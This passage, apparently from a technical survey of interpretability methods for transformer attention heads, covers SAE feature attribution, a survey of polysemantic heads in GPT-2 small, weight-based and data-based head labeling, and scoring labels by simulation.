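Friedman and colleagues looked for such distractors in GPT-2 small by expressing the attention scores, as well as the values, in terms of features. They trained a separate SAE on each head, so they did not have to divide features among heads. In the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had a suppression rule of this kind. Researchers who look only at the texts that most activate a feature will tend to miss these rules, because a distractor keeps the activation low.

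They also tried to predict when a feature is active from simple rules, such as "If" followed later by "then". About 100 rules per feature worked well for most features, though less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate a feature's strongest activations from positions where it was completely inactive.

If we freeze the normalisation scales as well as the patterns, we can trace a feature further back by splitting the residual stream at each source position into the outputs of earlier layers, and then splitting those outputs into features. Kissane and colleagues call this recursive direct feature attribution. On the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", they traced a layer 10 feature at the end of the prompt to the word "is", and from there to a layer 2 feature that activates after "Dave". Information about the name had apparently moved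 to the end of the prompt through "is".

The chain stops at every MLP because an MLP is not linear. In this example the largest contribution to the residual stream feature at "is" came from the MLP in layer 5 (3.14, compared with 2.61 from the attention heads in layer 2), so the route through "Dave" is only part of the explanation.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues used the weight-based shares to inspect all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each head, one researcher looked at the ten features with the highest shares, using the same displays as for the interpretability ratings, and noted what the features had in common.

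| Head | What its top features have in common |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Variants of "of" (the top six features) |
| 3.0 | Repeated tokens (eight of the ten) |
| 4.11 | The previous token |
| 6.9 | Induction |
| 7.9 | Phrases that give reasons, such as "because" and "for which" |
| 8.1 | Copying prepositions from earlier in the text |
| 10.5 | Tense and counterfactuals, such as "if", "had" and "would" |
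| 10.6 | Official titles |

Features in the first four layers mostly concerned single tokens and short phrases. They became more abstract up to layer 9 or so, and in the last layer they were mostly grammatical again. The survey also recovered roles that earlier studies had found by other means, including induction heads, a previous-token head and duplicate-token heads. This agreement is some evidence that the method picks up real behavior.

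The main result concerns how many heads have a single role.

| Top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 118 | 81.9% |

Only the 14 heads in the first row are candidates for a single role, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic. The figure falls to 85 per cent if we also count the eight heads with minor exceptions as having one role.

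Kissane and colleagues point out that ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has a single role, though unrelated features are good evidence against it. Each layer's dictionary has tens of thousands of features for 12 heads, so a head's second role may first appear at the eleventh feature on the list. They therefore describe their figure as a lower bound on the share of polysemantic heads.

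The survey's count of polysemantic heads isn't a strict lower bound, because it may include heads with a single, abstract role. The researcher classed head 5.10 as polysemantic because its features tracked several unrelated topics, but we could equally say that its one role is to track the topic. An SAE may also learn misleading features, or split one behavior across many features. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to answer multiple-choice questions, and found that it also helps to classify sentiment and continue dialogues. The features are entirely different in the three cases, but in each one the head finds content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copies it. Their best guess, which they hold with some doubt, is that the head has one role. A list of its top output features would probably have looked like a mixture of roles.

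The case that a head has a single role is stronger if that role accounts for most of what the head does on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* comes closer to showing this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. This mechanism explains 76.9 per cent of the head's impact across the training distribution. The rest could come from another role or reflect a flaw in the description of this one.

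*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly cites the survey as a failure to interpret more than 90 per cent of the heads. The survey suggested roles for many of those heads and concluded that they have more than one.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar survey of a larger model. Luger and colleagues have put every head of Gemma 3 1B online to browse, but without labels. Most earlier work dealt with narrow behaviors, so *From Concepts to Components* (2025) describes it as an open question whether researchers can attribute arbitrary concepts to heads at all, and proposes a general method for doing so. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes one small model from 2019, and it depends on one set of SAEs and one researcher's judgement.

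### Head 10.2: two roles under ablation

Kissane and colleagues checked several of their conclusions with experiments that don't use an SAE. The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it has two unrelated roles. Some of these features copy a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", where the 8 repeats. Others continue a web address, for example with the random-looking characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/".

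When the heads of layer 10 were ablated one at a time on sets of artificial prompts written for each of the two tasks, removing head 10.2 increased the loss the most on both sets. The head therefore matters for both tasks, although the experiment doesn't compare it with heads in other layers or show how it contributes.

### Heads 5.1 and 5.5: long and short prefixes

Language models tend to have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, but their top features suggested that they differ. If a text contains "A B C" and later "B", ordinary induction predicts "C" because one token matches. Most of the examples for head 5.1 involved a longer match, where the later text repeats "A B" rather than just "B".

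To test this, Kissane and colleagues used the induction score, the average attention a head gives to the token that induction would predict next. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with just one matching token.

Next, the researchers took real text in which at least two tokens matched and replaced the earlier of the two, so that only one token still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it almost stopped attending to the predicted token. Head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

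The induction score measures where a head attends, so these tests show when each head attends to the predicted token but not what it writes. Kissane and colleagues therefore also measured each head's direct logit attribution to that token. Head 5.1's contribution rose sharply once two or more tokens matched, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. The two heads are less redundant than they look, and labeling both "induction heads" would miss this difference. The split may not occur in every model, because an earlier study found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model.

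### The "and" signal

In the tests of the positional signal in indirect object identification, 93 per cent of the logit difference survived when the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", compared with 43 per cent when "alongside" replaced "and". Kissane and colleagues tried five other replacements, which also lowered it, to between 29 per cent for "including" and 68 per cent for "plus". Their conclusion that the positional signal consists entirely of position relative to "and" seems too strong, because an average of about 42 per cent of the logit difference survived across all six replacements. The heads may also respond to words with a similar function. One of the related features, in layer 3, activates on repeated tokens that previously came before either "and" or "or".

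The features also let researchers follow the signal from head to head. Two of the three layer 5 features behind the finding mattered most when the repeated name had come before "and", and the third mattered most when it had come after. Path patching identified the same three features in the value vectors of the later heads that steer the name movers, so those heads pass the signal on.

Kissane and colleagues then examined one such route, from layer 5 through head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. They split both sides of the attention score into features and looked at how strongly head 9.9 attends to the second name in the sentence.

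- In "Mary and John … John", the repeated name came after "and". The features lower the attention to the second name, "John", which is the wrong answer.
- In "John and Mary … John", the repeated name came before "and". The features raise the attention to the second name, "Mary", which is the right answer.

The 2022 study described heads like 8.6 as suppressing attention to the repeated name, but on half of the prompts this route also directs attention toward the other name. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62 per cent of the variance in this part of the attention score, and pairs that included an SAE's error term explained about 15 per cent.

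### Features that several heads write

The survey ranks features by one head's share, which favors features that depend mainly on that head. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it misses anything several heads do together. Three heads contribute to the "Which" question feature, for example.

He, Wang and colleagues estimated how common this is. They trained a replacement, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), for each attention layer of Pythia-160M. Each replacement has about 6,000 small units in place of the layer's 12 heads. Each unit has its own value weights and writes along a single direction, and only 64 units are active at a time. They calculated how many of the original heads account for 90 per cent of each unit's output.

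| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about a half |
| 2 | about a quarter |
| 3 | about an eighth |
| more than 3 | about an eighth |

About half of the units therefore draw on more than one head. The paper's main text gives a figure of about a quarter, which would fit if that figure includes only units that need three or more heads.

A feature shared by several heads may be a sign of attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model spreads more attention behaviors over its heads than it has heads, so that some behaviors are visible only in the combination. But heads can also share a feature because they do similar things. For example, one Lorsa unit predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language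 model. They would find an example convincing if the behavior made little sense in any single head but became clear across several heads together.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in a small network trained for research on in-context learning, second-layer heads gave the correct token only about 0.8 of their attention on average. Concentrating one head's attention more sharply often made the network perform worse when the other heads were active. This would be surprising if each head worked independently, so it is preliminary evidence that the heads' apparent imperfections partly complement one another.

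A head can be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes along only one direction, so later components need other neurons to tell its roles apart. A head can write along a different direction for each role, and when it does, we can label it feature by feature without considering the other heads.

When several heads share a feature, it makes more sense to label the feature and list the contributing heads than to attribute it to just one. We can add up each source token's direct contributions over all the heads, as in the bottom row of the invented example, to see what information they supply together. To test the label, we should ablate the heads as a group, because removing one may have little effect if the others still write the feature.

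### Heads that share keys and values

GPT-2 computes separate keys and values for every head. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern and z vector. It also has its own block of the output matrix, so both attribution formulas still work. The only change is that the heads in a group use the same value vector $v_j$ when we split contributions by source position.

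To test one head by intervention, we have to edit its z vector, because editing a value vector changes the input to every head in its group. Sharing value vectors may also make it harder to attribute a feature to one head. Two heads in a group that attend to the same tokens will have nearly the same z vector, so an SAE can detect a feature about equally well from either one. Its encoder may then give one head more weight for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

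Lorsa avoids part of the problem by not copying the model's groups. He et al. trained it on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, and report that leaving out the grouping did not hurt performance. But Lorsa's units share weights in a different way, with blocks of 64 or more using the same query and key weights. He et al. acknowledge that this leaves some doubt about whether we can understand the units one at a time.

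### Reconstruction error

Attribution can assign to features only the part of a head's output that the SAE captures. The rest ends up in the error term and belongs to no feature, and the head's list of top features won't show that it is missing.

Kissane and colleagues checked how much this matters for indirect object identification by replacing one attention layer's output at a time with its reconstruction. The logit difference stayed about the same in layers 1 to 6 and dropped noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in layers 9 to 11, but there the model's predictions as a whole moved far from the original ones. The team suspects that the dictionaries for layers 9 to 11 lack features for the negative name movers, which normally lower the logit difference.

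The "and" signal comes from layers that the SAEs reconstruct well, which makes that finding more reliable. Reconstruction error was larger in the later layers, which contain the name movers, so Kissane and colleagues could not trace the whole circuit through features. They suggest that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that most names are too rare for the SAE to learn.

A second method may not reveal what the first one missed. He et al. found that Lorsa and SAEs trained on the same attention layer tend to err on the same tokens and in similar directions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A more direct check is to split the error vector by head and compare each head's slice with its z vector. If the slice is large by comparison, the head's top features describe only part of what it writes.

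## Writing a head's label from its outputs

Labeling a head means turning its attribution scores and lists of features into a description in words. A person can do this, but large models have thousands of heads, so researchers have begun to use another language model to write the labels. The label depends on the evidence used to write it. The four main kinds of evidence are the head's weights, its outputs on a sample of text, its effect on a later neuron, and its top SAE features.

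### Labels from the weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe heads without running the model. Their method, MAPS, calculates what a head would write if it attended to one token and nothing else. For a source token $s$ with embedding $e_s$ and a candidate next token $t$ with unembedding row $u_t$, the score is

$$M_{st} = u_t \cdot (W_O W_V e_s).$$

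This is direct logit attribution with the attention weight set to 1, the normalisation left out, and a token's embedding in place of the residual stream vector. Scoring every pair of tokens gives a matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary entry, or about 2.5 billion scores for a vocabulary of 50,000. A head that copies tokens has high scores along the diagonal, and one that maps countries to their capitals has a high score where the row for "France" meets the column for "Paris". In five of their six models, Elhelo and Geva first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP, which should make them more like the inputs to later heads.

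Researchers can search the matrix for a relation chosen in advance. Elhelo and Geva collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital and word to antonym. A head's relation score is the share of pairs in which the target is among the highest-scoring tokens in the source's row (usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). They count a head as implementing the relation if its score reaches 15 per cent. As a check, they replaced the heads with random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed the threshold, compared with 250 real heads. No random matrices passed in the other five models.

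A list of relations can't reveal a role that nobody thought to include, so they also let GPT-4o describe heads freely. It can't read billions of scores, so they had to choose which ones to show it. Taking the highest scores in the matrix would favor tokens with long embeddings, because doubling the length of $e_s$ doubles every score in its row. The highest scores might also come from only a few rows. Elhelo and Geva instead rank source tokens by a saliency ratio, which measures how much the head lengthens or shortens each embedding:

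$$\sigma_s = \frac{\lVert W_O W_V e_s\rVert}{\lVert e_s\rVert}.$$

In GPT-2 XL, the mappings selected by saliency and those with the highest scores overlapped by only 1 per cent on average, so the choice of selection method matters.

1. Take the 30 tokens with the highest saliency.
2. For each one, list the five tokens with the highest scores in its row.
3. Ask GPT-4o to describe the inputs in one sentence and the clearest pattern in another, or to answer "Unclear".

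For head 16.11 of Pythia 6.9B, the list maps "weeks" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". GPT-4o wrote that the head maps periods of time to longer ones. Head 15.3 maps "Roosevelt" to years such as 1943 and 1936, and "Confederate" to 1863 and 1864. GPT-4o described the inputs as historical figures and events and the outputs as years that matter to them.

Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of them. The rate was 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers and 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers.

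Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads. They counted a pattern as present only if they could see it in at least 20 of the 30 lines. In 80 per cent of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. When there was one, it nearly always found it, and the students rated fewer than 2 per cent of its descriptions as poor. But in 87 per cent of its mistakes, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is typical, it did this for about 17 per cent of all heads, which would reduce the 62 per cent to about 45. The students also read GPT-4o's description alongside the list, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

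### How well the weights predict behavior

The students judged only whether a description fits the list. For the 20 relations, Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the list fits what the head does on real text, but they did not test this for GPT-4o's labels.

They ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output at the last token onto the vocabulary, and recalculated the relation scores from these outputs. They first made every head attend only to the word in question. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the original and recalculated scores was then at least 0.67 for 17 of 19 relations. The exceptions were products and their makers (0.46) and jobs and their workplaces (0.44).

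With normal attention, some correlations stayed the same, such as 0.85 for country to capital, and others fell. The correlation for a word and its last letter dropped from 0.67 to 0.36, and the one for copying names in Pythia 6.9B dropped from 0.94 to 0.62. Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small shows why. Its weights correctly predict what it writes when it attends to a name, but not when it will attend to one. Judged by its weights, it copies 88 per cent of names. Its output promoted the name only 23 per cent of the time on "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92 per cent of the time on a prompt that listed names and their copies.

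Elhelo and Geva also set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on questions that need the relation.

| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B | Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | Noun to pronoun | 105 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
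| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In Pythia 12B, the heads clearly matter for the relation, and removing the capital heads left accuracy on two unrelated tasks unchanged. The results for Llama-3.1 70B are much weaker, possibly because others of its 5,120 heads can compute the same relation or because its MLPs do most of the computation. The test also gives little evidence about any single head, because Elhelo and Geva removed dozens at a time, including many below their own threshold of 15 per cent. For capitals in Pythia 12B, they removed 75 heads, although only 31 reached that threshold.

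The comparison with earlier work on GPT-2 small is more useful for judging individual heads. From the weights alone, MAPS classified all three main name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, including six known backups. This fits with self-repair, since a backup head needs the right output weights even if it rarely uses them. But MAPS missed two of the known backups, and it found several other relations in each of the five name movers.

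The main limitation is that the matrix contains only pairs of single tokens, so it can't express a role that depends on an idiom or on position. It also works less well in early layers. Because it leaves out the bias terms and the whole QK circuit, an induction head may look just like any other copying head. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gives a language model most of the weights of a small character-level network, along with a Python tool, and asks it which of the network's 24 heads are induction heads. The model may analyze the query and key weights, which the matrix omits, but it may not run any part of the network.

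### Labels from outputs on data

We can instead run the model on a set of texts and describe what the head wrote. The simplest way is to project each output onto the vocabulary and count which tokens come up most often. The list tends to be repetitive, because tokens with similar meanings have similar unembedding directions. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) avoids this repetition with simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm that rebuilds all of a head's outputs from a few rows of the unembedding.

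1. Collect the head's output on every text in the set. Call what remains to be explained the remainder, which at first is the whole output.
2. For each vocabulary token, take the dot product of its unembedding row with the remainder on each text, and add up the absolute values.
3. Add the token with the largest total to the list.
4. Find the combination of all the listed directions that best fits the outputs, subtract it from them to get the new remainder, and return to step 2.

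Suppose a head writes (4, 1) on one text and (4, −1) on another, and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Direction | Total in the first round | Total in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "American" | (1, 0) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 |
| "Americans" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.8 + 2.6 = 6.4 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| "German" | (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The algorithm gives "American" and "German". It skips "Americans", which has the second-highest first total, because "Americans" explains little that "American" doesn't already explain.

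Basile and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, after averaging each head's output over the tokens of a question. The labels in the table are theirs.

| Head | Label | Top five tokens from the algorithm | Top five from counting projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
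| 24.20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| 25.14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| 30.28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The lists for months and numbers are much clearer than the alternatives. Head 18.27 is harder to judge, because someone who saw only the last column would probably label it "the pandemic", and "Politics" doesn't obviously cover "COVID".

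The algorithm adds up absolute values, so it can also hide whether a head raises or lowers a token. In the invented example, the head raises "German" on one text and lowers it on the other. A head that lowered "December" on every text would still have "December" on its list, so we should check that the coefficients are positive before writing "promotes months".

To find heads for a chosen concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the vocabulary to words for that concept and rank the heads by how much of their output can be rebuilt from those words. They then reverse the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads for country names (0.8 per cent of the total) made Mistral-7B noticeably worse on questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more slowly. When they chose heads by average logit instead, performance on both kinds of question fell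 equally.

They had similar results with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that writes captions for images. Reversing 16 color heads cut the number of color words to 18 per cent of its original level, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91 per cent. For example, "a pink sweater" became "a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 color heads by five produced 2.4 times as many color words. Their method's advantage over choosing heads by average logit was smaller when they tried to make Mistral-7B less toxic. On one of the two datasets, reversing 32 heads reduced toxic responses to 66 per cent of the original number, compared with 71 per cent for heads chosen by average logit.

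These experiments show that the heads affect the concept, but the test is generous because reversing an output removes the head's contribution and then adds its opposite, which makes the direct effect twice that of zero ablation. Basile and colleagues also tested groups of heads chosen for a concept, rather than the labels of the four heads in the table. The choice of words also affects which heads the method selects. In Gemma3-12B, they had to exclude sentiment words of more than one token, because otherwise the method could select heads that specialize in writing single letters.

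Labels from data avoid one weakness of MAPS, since the outputs reflect where the head actually attended. But they hold only for texts similar to those in the data. For example, head 25.14 writes months on trivia questions, but this is no evidence about what it writes in program code.

### Labels from the effect on a later neuron

The methods so far produce tokens without saying when the head promotes them. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, describe the context by narrowing the question to a single token. They start with next-token neurons, which are MLP neurons whose output weights closely match the embedding of one token. When such a neuron is highly active, its token is usually the model's top prediction. They measure how much a head activates the neuron with

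$$\text{attribution} = h \cdot w_{\text{in}},$$

where $h$ is the head output and $w_{\text{in}}$ is the neuron's input weights. This has the same form as direct logit attribution, with the neuron's input weights in place of the unembedding direction. It applies to heads in the neuron's own layer or an earlier one.

1. Find the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activate the neuron most. Cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron keeps at least 80 per cent of its activation.
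2. On each prompt, call a head active if its attribution is more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.
3. Keep the heads that are active on 25 to 75 per cent of the prompts.
4. Show GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts and ask what makes the head active.

All of the prompts lead to the same next word, so GPT-4 has to find what distinguishes the ones on which the head is active. One head activates the "as" neuron after "will be available as early as" but not after "other kinds of work, such as". GPT-4 wrote that this head responds to phrases about an approximate time, a range or a comparison. One head activates the "number" neuron for rankings ("debuted at number one") and another does so for identification ("passport number"). Someone working from a list of promoted tokens might have labeled both heads "number".

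To score a label, Neo and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 with ten new prompts and asked whether the head would be active on each. They describe the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The first is the share of active prompts that GPT-4 calls active, and the second is the share of inactive prompts that it calls inactive:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

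The formula they print is different:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}+\frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right).$$

Here the first term is the share of GPT-4's "active" answers that are right, and the second is the same share for its "inactive" answers. Suppose the head is active on eight of the ten prompts, and GPT-4 labels four of those eight active and the other six prompts inactive. The score is 0.75 by the description and 0.67 by the printed formula.

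It's unclear which version they used. If GPT-4 puts no prompts in one class, they use only the other term. That exception makes sense only for the printed formula, because they had already removed test sets in which every prompt was truly active or every prompt was truly inactive. Under this rule, a labeler that answered "active" for every prompt would still score 0.8 in the example.

The scores were low. On GPT-2 Large, the mean was 0.571 with 10 example prompts, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30, while guessing should give about 0.5. The means were above a random baseline in all five models tested, and the difference in distributions was statistically significant. So the labels contain some information, but the typical label is a poor guide to when its head is active, and the good examples come from the upper end of the range of scores.

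Neo and colleagues also zero-ablated the heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on active prompts than on inactive ones, which supports the claim that the heads help predict it. The drops were small, though, and Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads or backups may have compensated.

Some heads, like induction heads, were active only when the prompt repeated an earlier phrase, but GPT-4 failed to identify this pattern. It described one such head as responding to "a more complex context or multiple ideas", and in other cases it cited prompt length, which was a side effect of how Neo and colleagues had shortened the prompts. The repetition was hard to identify because each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the active prompts had no words in common. Splitting the attribution by source position and marking the tokens that contributed most might have made the repetition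 easier to see.

### Labels from features

All three methods tend to give each head or neuron a single label. MAPS prompts GPT-4o for one sentence about the clearest pattern, so the label may omit a second role even if it's visible in the list. Feldhus and Kopf raise the same objection to methods that give each neuron a single description. With an attention-output SAE, we can describe each feature separately.

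We first use weight-based head attribution and direct feature attribution to find the head's main features. The writer describes each feature using the tokens it promotes and suppresses, some texts on which it is active, and the source tokens that contributed to its activation. The writer then groups the descriptions. Head 10.2 of GPT-2 small, for example, would get two labels, one for copying digits and one for continuing web addresses, instead of one vague label for both.

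Much of this work can be automated. Ten of the sixteen studies in Feldhus and Kopf's table use language models to describe SAE features. But the usual procedure is to give the language model texts that activate a feature, so the description may cover when the feature is active but not how it affects the prediction. Existing descriptions are a good starting point, but an output-based label also needs the promoted and suppressed tokens.

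A feature's description can also be too narrow. *From Concepts to Components* starts with a feature and finds its heads by measuring how closely each head's output aligns with the feature's direction. In Gemma 2 2B, five heads stood out for a "French" feature. Reversing them cut the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85 to 2 per cent, so "French" seems to be a good label for their joint effect. But with five heads for "San Francisco" reversed, the model listed New York and London when asked for cities in California, so either the feature or the heads involve more than one city. The similarity measure also ignores the length of an output, so a head could score highly while writing very little.

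### Rules for writing a label

The writer of a head's label needs to see the tokens that the head suppresses as well as those it promotes. In the models that Elhelo and Geva examined, 20 to 36 per cent of the heads with a known relation suppressed at least one kind of token. Their GPT-4o procedure listed only the highest scores, so it would have missed the main role of a negative name mover. Listing the lowest scores in each row as well would fix this.

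It helps to let the writer abstain and to check that it does so when it should. GPT-4o could answer "Unclear" but still described patterns that people couldn't see. A useful control is to mix in lists from random matrices, like those Elhelo and Geva used to set their threshold. If the writer finds patterns in 15 per cent of the random lists, we should expect a similar problem among the real ones. Asking more than once and with different wording also helps, because descriptions vary with the prompt and the choice of model, as Feldhus and Kopf warn.

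Say which evidence the label rests on, and don't claim more than that evidence supports.

| Evidence | A label it could support |
|---|---|
| Weights | Would promote a country's capital if it attended to the country |
| Outputs on data | Writes the names of months on trivia questions |
| Effect on a neuron | Helps to predict "number" in phrases such as "number one" |
| Features | Contributes to features that copy digits and to others that continue web addresses |

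A head's label should include both kinds of evidence when they disagree. If the weights suggest that a head copies names but it rarely does so on real text, the head may be a backup, or the sample may lack the contexts in which it copies them.

Finally, a label should be tested on different text from the text used to write it. Neo and colleagues took their test prompts from a separate part of the dataset, and Basile and colleagues chose heads on training questions and measured the effects on others. But Neo and colleagues again selected prompts that strongly activate the neuron, so their test doesn't show how well the labels do on ordinary text, which a fair test set should include.

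*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody can formally verify a description in words or run it in place of the head. It proposes replacing heads with programs, which harms the model's performance on other tasks less than deleting the same heads does. A label in words can't be tested that way, but it can still be specific enough to yield predictions about new text, as scoring by simulation requires.

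## Scoring labels by simulation

If a label is accurate, someone who has read only the label should be able to predict what the head does on new text. Simulation scoring automates this test by using a language model as the reader. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to write and score labels for the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Other researchers have since applied it to SAE features, including features of attention outputs.

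### The procedure

1. Show a language model some texts that activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short label.
2. Give a second model, the simulator, the label and some new texts without the activations. It predicts an activation for every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$ over all the tokens:

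$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

Suppose the label is "names of months" and the new text is "closed until June 3". The true activations on the four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9 and 0. Both sets average 2.5. The true activations differ from their average by −2.5, −2.5, 5.5 and −0.5, and the predictions by −2.5, −1.5, 6.5 and −2.5. The products of these paired differences add up to 47. The squared differences add up to 43 for the true activations and 57 for the predictions, so the score is 47 / √(43 × 57), or about 0.95.

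The simulator missed the weak activation on "3", but this barely lowered the score because the large activation on "June" dominates the sum. The score also ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 10, 90 and 0 would get 0.95 too.

Most of the original labels scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3 per cent, had labels that scored at least 0.8. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) calculates an average score of 0.160 for a sample of 400 neurons. A low score alone doesn't show whether the label is wrong, the neuron has no role simple enough for a short label, or the simulator is weak.

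Labels can also score higher if we change what they describe. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, scores for neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in the same layer, wrote a label for each, and adjusted the direction so that its activations agreed better with the simulator's predictions. Scores for these directions averaged 0.718. Because the researchers adjusted the directions to be easy to describe, the higher scores are not evidence that the model uses them.

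### Choosing what to predict for a head

A neuron has one activation per token, but a head writes a vector. To score a head's label, we first have to reduce that vector to a single number, and how we do this determines what the score measures.

| Quantity to predict | What a high score would support |
|---|---|
| The activation of an attention-output feature | The label describes when the feature is present, whichever heads wrote it |
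| One head's contribution to that activation | The label describes when this head helps to write the feature |
| The head's contribution to a logit or logit difference | The label describes when the head raises or lowers the chosen token |
| Whether the head is active or inactive | The label describes when the head crosses a threshold, but not how strongly it acts |

Neo and colleagues' classification score for head labels is of the last kind, but most published scores are for whole features. When several heads write a feature, as with the "Which" question feature, a whole-feature score tests a label for the layer, so a head that supplies a fifth of the feature would get the same score as one that supplies half.

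The logit contribution is the closest match to an output-based label. Heads can lower logits, so the simulator's scale must include negative numbers. The scorer must also choose tokens that match the label. For "promotes months", using "December" alone would test a narrower claim, so we could average the head's contributions to the twelve month names and subtract its average contribution to the whole vocabulary.

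Correlation also ignores any constant part of the contribution. If a head adds almost exactly two logits to "bottom" on every text, there is little variation to predict and the score is meaningless. The scorer should therefore report the average contribution as well.

### Scores for attention-output features

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) scored labels for attention-output features separately from those for MLP-output and residual-stream features. They trained JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs at each site in layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and the attention SAEs used the concatenated z vectors. Gemini Flash wrote labels for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, then used the labels to simulate the features' activations.

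Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that attention outputs and layer 20 "seem to perform worst". They add that this fits their other findings, which suggests that the dictionaries may be worse there. They plot the scores for each site and layer but don't state the averages or the size of the gap in the text.

Attention features may also be harder to simulate. To predict when the "board" induction feature activates, a simulator has to detect that "black" appeared earlier and that "board" followed it, whereas for a feature that activates on a particular word, it only has to find that word.

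Another limitation, which affects all the sites, is that Gemini Flash simulated activations on the same texts it had used to write the labels. It no longer had the true activations during the simulation, but a label that fits only those texts would still score well. The scores are therefore probably higher than they would be on new text.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also scored an SAE with random weights on the layer 20 residual stream. Its features scored much lower than those of trained SAEs, but their average was still clearly above zero, so a positive score is weak evidence that a feature means anything. Chen cites a more worrying 2026 result from Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs of transformers with random weights also got good automated scores.

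Five people also judged whether each of 405 of the same features had mostly one meaning, without knowing which SAE design it came from. A third of these features came from attention outputs. The ratings were similar for the three designs, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't break them down by site. Lieberum and colleagues reprint both sets of results for Gemma Scope, also without a breakdown.

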